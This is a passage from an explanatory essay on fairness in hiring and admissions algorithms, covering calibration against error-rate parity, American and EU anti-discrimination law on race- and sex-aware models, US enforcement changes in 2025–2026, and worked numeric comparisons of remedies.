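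Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, examines similar complaints in an invented hiring case. Of 500 male and 500 female applicants, 180 men but only 20 women are qualified, because past sexism kept women from gaining experience. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 194 men and 66 women. Of those approved, 84% of the men and 27% of the women are qualified.

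The committee's approval is therefore much better evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. To restore calibration, the employer would have to treat women more strictly or men more leniently. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks fairness gives no reason to do either. Some of the men the committee rejected might complain, but only 18 of those 306 were qualified, and helping them would reduce the chances of qualified women. He admits that these considerations are not conclusive.

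As noted earlier, an employer interested only in accuracy would require a recorded grade of 1.375 from Lena's group, whose average skill is lower, and 1.25 from group A. If the employer used 1.25 for both, Lippert-Rasmussen's reasoning suggests that applicants from A would have no complaint of unfairness. That reasoning doesn't answer Paul's complaint, which is about a cut-off for Lena's group that is well below A's.

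Lippert-Rasmussen is open in principle to adjusting decisions afterwards to equalize error rates, even if this worsens calibration. But he does not claim that such adjustments are justified once we consider other aims, such as preventing crime when courts use risk scores. He also doubts that there is a basic reason not to compound injustice, so he would not rely on Hellman's principle to answer Paul.

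Part of Paul's complaint is about who bears the burden of the remedy. Selecting at equal rates instead of by highest predicted skill takes places from 43 people in A, none of whom decided how to fund Lena's school. Barocas and colleagues note that the middle view puts the burden on the employer or college, which may pass it on to applicants, while the broad view puts it on taxpayers.

Training could reduce the conflict. If a course taught Lena what her school did not, her predicted skill would rise to 1.2, above Paul's 1.1. An employer that judged applicants by their skill after training would then have reason to choose her. But she might take another job before the employer had recovered the cost of the course, so an employer that cares only about profit may not offer it, even if the course would benefit society by more than it cost.

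## Which of these remedies does the law allow?

The law may forbid an employer to help Maria or Lena by lowering the cut-off for her group. Under American law, whether a remedy is legal depends on how it uses group membership and depends little on how the disadvantage arose. Under European law, it also depends on whether the applicants who gain are as well qualified as those they displace. In the American examples below, A and B are racial groups.

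### Different cut-offs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A rule Congress added in 1991 (U.S. Code, 2011) forbids them to use any of these characteristics to adjust scores on employment tests, set different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results". According to National Academies Press' *Issues in Equity and Law*, the rule ended the Employment Service's separate percentiles, about which the Labor and Justice Departments had reached opposite conclusions.

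The rule makes no exception for a biased test. If prejudiced assessors took 0.5 off every test result in B, lowering B's cut-off by the same amount would select exactly the right people, but it would still be illegal. The employer could instead have new assessors regrade the tests without names, or replace the test for everyone. The rule does not cover college admissions. It also does not mention cut-offs that depend on an applicant's school, so it would not by itself stop an American employer from copying British contextual offers.

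Whether the 1991 rule applies to statistical models is less certain. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law professor Pauline Kim (2022) suggests that a model that reads only existing records, such as résumés, may not count as an employment test, because applicants perform no task for it. That argument would be harder to make for the score in the running example, which includes a work-sample test. Kim thinks that even if the rule did not apply, selecting a fixed share of each race would probably violate the general ban on discrimination, because it works like a quota.

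### Different feature weights

An employer that gives the work-sample test more weight for B changes only the conclusion it draws from the test results, not the results themselves. A critic could answer that the final score is the result that matters, and that the employer has altered it on the basis of race. The 1991 rule does not mention feature weights, and Kim knew of no court decision on race-aware models.

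Kim argues that using race while building a model is not always discrimination. A rejected white applicant must show that the employer decided against him because of race, and showing that a fairer procedure lowered his chances is not enough. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, and the court held that a man who then faced more competitors had suffered no legal harm. By the same reasoning, she says, an employer may collect more data on one race, discard supervisors' ratings that understate Black employees' work, or choose a less biased label.

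Kim extends the argument, more cautiously, to models that use race to score applicants. Such a model can give each group the feature weights that suit it. Some people in each group gain and others lose, depending on their other features, and nobody has set a target for the result. She also doubts that a rejected applicant can show what would have happened otherwise, because developers could have built many equally good models, and removing one person from the training data can change the decision about someone else.

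The Supreme Court's test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) supports the opposite conclusion. Under that test, a court changes one thing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes. With the separate weights derived earlier, and 0.5 added to grades in B, an applicant with recorded grades of 0 and a test result of 2.0 scores 0.57 in A and 1.13 in B. At a cut-off of 1.0, he passes only in B, so race alone decides the outcome. Kim replies that courts should compare the designer's choices rather than change a variable inside the model. That reply is strongest for complicated models with no obvious alternative. It is weaker in the running example, where the alternative is a single formula for everyone and the applicant can easily calculate his score under it.

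Kim reports that Jason Bent treats a race-aware fairness constraint as discrimination but defends it as lawful affirmative action. She objects that this approach puts a heavy burden of justification on employers that are only removing a bias.

### Discarding a model, and using race in admissions

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit from minority firefighters. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the exam would have made it liable.

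Kim reads the case as protecting candidates who had studied for an exam under announced rules. She points out that the Court allowed employers to consider race when designing a fair test, before anyone takes it. On this reading, an employer with a biased model can replace it for future applicants, but takes a greater risk if it discards a ranking after seeing which race ranked higher.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It holds that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under this view, an employer could still drop a feature because it predicts badly, but not to get more people from B hired.

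In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Colleges must therefore take race out of their models, and they can no longer set cut-offs by race to make their classes more diverse. The ruling concerned universities, but according to HR Dive (2026), lawyers expected it to deter employers too. Kim's case for separate weights predates the decision and is now harder to use in admissions.

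The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the Supreme Court still allows race-based remedies for specific, identified past discrimination that broke the law. This exception resembles matching a remedy to the source of the bias, which is why Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, whom Kim discusses, have urged developers to measure historical discrimination. Kim expects the approach to succeed rarely, because discrimination by society in general does not count, unequal results alone do not prove a discriminatory purpose, and few public bodies will gather evidence against themselves. A public university might have a case if it proved that its own instructors had marked down students from B, but probably not if it had only received such grades from other institutions.

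Regrading raises fewer difficulties. If a blind regrade shows that an instructor marked a student 2 points too low, the university can correct the record based on evidence about that student's own work, as it would for a student from A.

### American enforcement in late 2026

Employers once had a strong legal reason to look for a remedy. As JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that a practice that disproportionately excludes minority candidates can be illegal even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Congress wrote this rule, known as disparate-impact liability, into Title VII in 1991. If a plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally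 effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The rule and the ban on adjusting scores can place conflicting demands on an employer. Desai, Gupta and Salem give Microsoft as an example in *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (2023). In 2020 a Labor Department office questioned whether the company's plan to double its number of Black managers and senior staff discriminated by race. At about the same time, the office announced that Microsoft would pay $3 million over hiring disparities that affected Asian applicants.

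Federal agencies have since given up most disparate-impact enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give these cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter to its chair from Representative Bobby Scott. The commission's enforcement plan still lists hiring technology as a priority, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the order makes it difficult to bring cases over tools that discriminate unintentionally.

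In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, reasoning that they push employers to make decisions by race. The office treats aptitude tests and SAT scores as presumptively job-related, and would hold an employer liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. Under this standard, an employer that screened on marked-down grades would face little risk of liability, since grades have at least a plausible connection to most jobs.

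Later that month the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). The Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). In October the commission also withdrew its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

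Two further proposals would make bias harder to find. In July the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines on validating tests that select groups at different rates. Employers rarely check whether a test predicts performance outside of validation studies, so without these studies fewer employers may notice a test that predicts badly for one group.

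The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII, and individuals can still sue under Title VII or state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The National Law Review also reports a projected final decision on the 1978 guidelines in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and says that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Former EEOC leaders have criticised the Justice Department for relying on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

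Some states have written rules for hiring algorithms. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 make an employer's testing for bias relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Employers in these states still have a reason to measure their models' effect on each group, whatever the federal agencies do.

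### Positive action in the European Union

European law lets member states help a disadvantaged group compete, but limits how far an employer can favour its members in the final choice. Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, trace the limits through four cases in the EU's Court of Justice, all about sex:

| Case | Measure to help women | Ruling |
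|---|---|---|
| Kalanke (1995) | Automatic priority over equally qualified men | Unlawful |
| Marschall (1997) | Priority over equally qualified men, unless an individual assessment favours the man | Lawful |
| Badeck (2000) | Reserved training places, and guaranteed interviews for women who meet all the requirements | Lawful |
| Abrahamsson (2000) | Priority for a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man | Unlawful, even if the difference is small |

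The last ruling bars most lower cut-offs for women, because they select women with lower scores over men with higher ones. Under the Badeck ruling, an employer could use two measures discussed earlier. It could reserve places for women like Lena on a training course that taught them what their schools had not, and it could guarantee qualified women an interview, though not a job.

Developers often go further, and Poe and El Mestari report that those behind several commercial hiring tools alter the training data, or the goal of training, until men and women pass at similar rates. They compare this to a quota and conclude that it is probably unlawful discrimination. Their argument is convincing when a tool offsets a real difference in qualifications. It is weaker if managers have underrated all women by the same amount, because a lower cut-off for women then selects the women who are in fact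 better qualified. The four cases do not settle that situation, because none of the employers claimed that the scores themselves were wrong. Lawyers also disagree about whether the same limits apply to race.

Developers may need records of ethnic origin, religion or health to find a bias, but data-protection law restricts the use of such records. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, including hiring and admissions tools, use them if they are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. Developers must limit access to the records and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Sex is not a specially restricted category, so developers can check for sex bias without this permission.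 Even with the permission, a correction that favours one group must still satisfy the equality directives.

### Models that see the group only in training

Many developers try to avoid these problems by using group membership to train a model but not to score applicants. Training can then penalise gaps between groups, while the finished model gives people with the same features the same score. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show how this approach can go wrong.

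In one experiment, a simulated company had hired purely on work experience. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and the women had longer hair. A standard model gave no weight to hair length, predicted past decisions with 96% accuracy, and selected women at 26% of the men's rate. A second model was trained to equalise the rates without using sex as an input. By rewarding long hair, it raised the women's selection rate to 105% of the men's, but its accuracy was only 74%. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places, while long-haired men with less experience gained them.

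In real hiring, hobbies, colleges and choice of words can reveal an applicant's sex, as hair does in the example. If the other features reveal sex exactly, a blind model can copy any rule that uses sex, so the blindness is only a formality. If they reveal it only partly, the model helps the people who most resemble typical members of the group. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for any given selection rates, no blind model is more accurate than group-specific thresholds on the best available prediction.

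They also tested the idea on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. A standard model trained on this data admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind method could raise this to at most 77.6%. It newly rejected 43 applicants, five of whom were women with features more typical of men. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%.

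The test favors thresholds because the researchers chose at random which women were falsely rejected, which leaves the true order among women intact. But it also shows that the legally safer method can harm the people it is meant to help. An employer that cannot use group membership when making decisions also cannot fully apply training under equal opportunity, because that remedy amounts to a separate threshold for each group.

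A model that ignores race when making decisions can still be illegal. Kim notes that someone who used race in training to find stand-ins for it, and then used those stand-ins to exclude people, would plainly be discriminating. She thinks a well-meaning designer is safest with a reason for each change, for example that a feature is unreliable or reflects past discrimination. An employer whose program deletes features until the racial gap disappears has no such reason. Finding the source of a bias therefore helps an employer defend its remedy as well as choose it.

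### Remedies that treat everyone alike

An employer can also correct the process for all applicants without using group membership at any stage of scoring. Suppose, as before, that half of B attended a school where every second student lost 2 points. Everyone else had fair instructors. With 1,000 applicants from each group and 280 places, the options compare as follows:

| What the employer does | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true skill |
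|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the score as it is | 159 | 121 | 1.42 |
| Drops grades and uses only the test | 140 | 140 | 1.30 |
| Uses one revised set of feature weights for everyone | 155 | 125 | 1.42 |
| Corrects grades and feature weights school by school | 145 | 135 | 1.45 |

Dropping grades equalises the selection rates because the test is fair to both groups, but it discards accurate grades along with biased ones. Revising the weights for everyone achieves little, since it discounts all applicants' grades for a fault at one school. Correcting by school selects the most skilled applicants. This method adds 1 point to all grades from the affected school and gives them less weight.

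It works this well only because everyone at that school belongs to B. Suppose half of A had gone there too, and the instructors had marked down only students from B. A correction that ignored group membership would add 0.5 to everyone's grades, which is too little for the students from B and too much for those from A. The employer would then select 153 people from A and 127 from B. Likewise, adjusting grades by course or instructor can correct for an instructor who is harsh with the whole class, but not for one who is harsh with only part of it.

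The legal risk of such a correction depends on its purpose. Kim notes that the Supreme Court appeared untroubled by the Top Ten Percent rule in Texas, although the state had adopted it to increase diversity. In 2024 the Court also declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school's new policy of reserving places for students from each middle school. The Office of Legal Counsel cites Justice Alito's dissent from that refusal to support its view that a racial purpose makes a neutral rule illegal. Under either view, an employer can defend its school correction by showing that it improves predictions of performance.

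An employer could also collect more information about everyone. In the earlier example where a quarter of B lost 2 points, suppose the employer kept A's weights for both groups but gave every applicant a second, equally good work-sample test. The correlation between score and true skill would rise to 0.943 in A and 0.873 in B. The figure for B is slightly higher than the 0.866 that separate feature weights achieve. The employer would have to pay for the extra tests, and applicants from B would still score 0.22 lower on average because of their grades.
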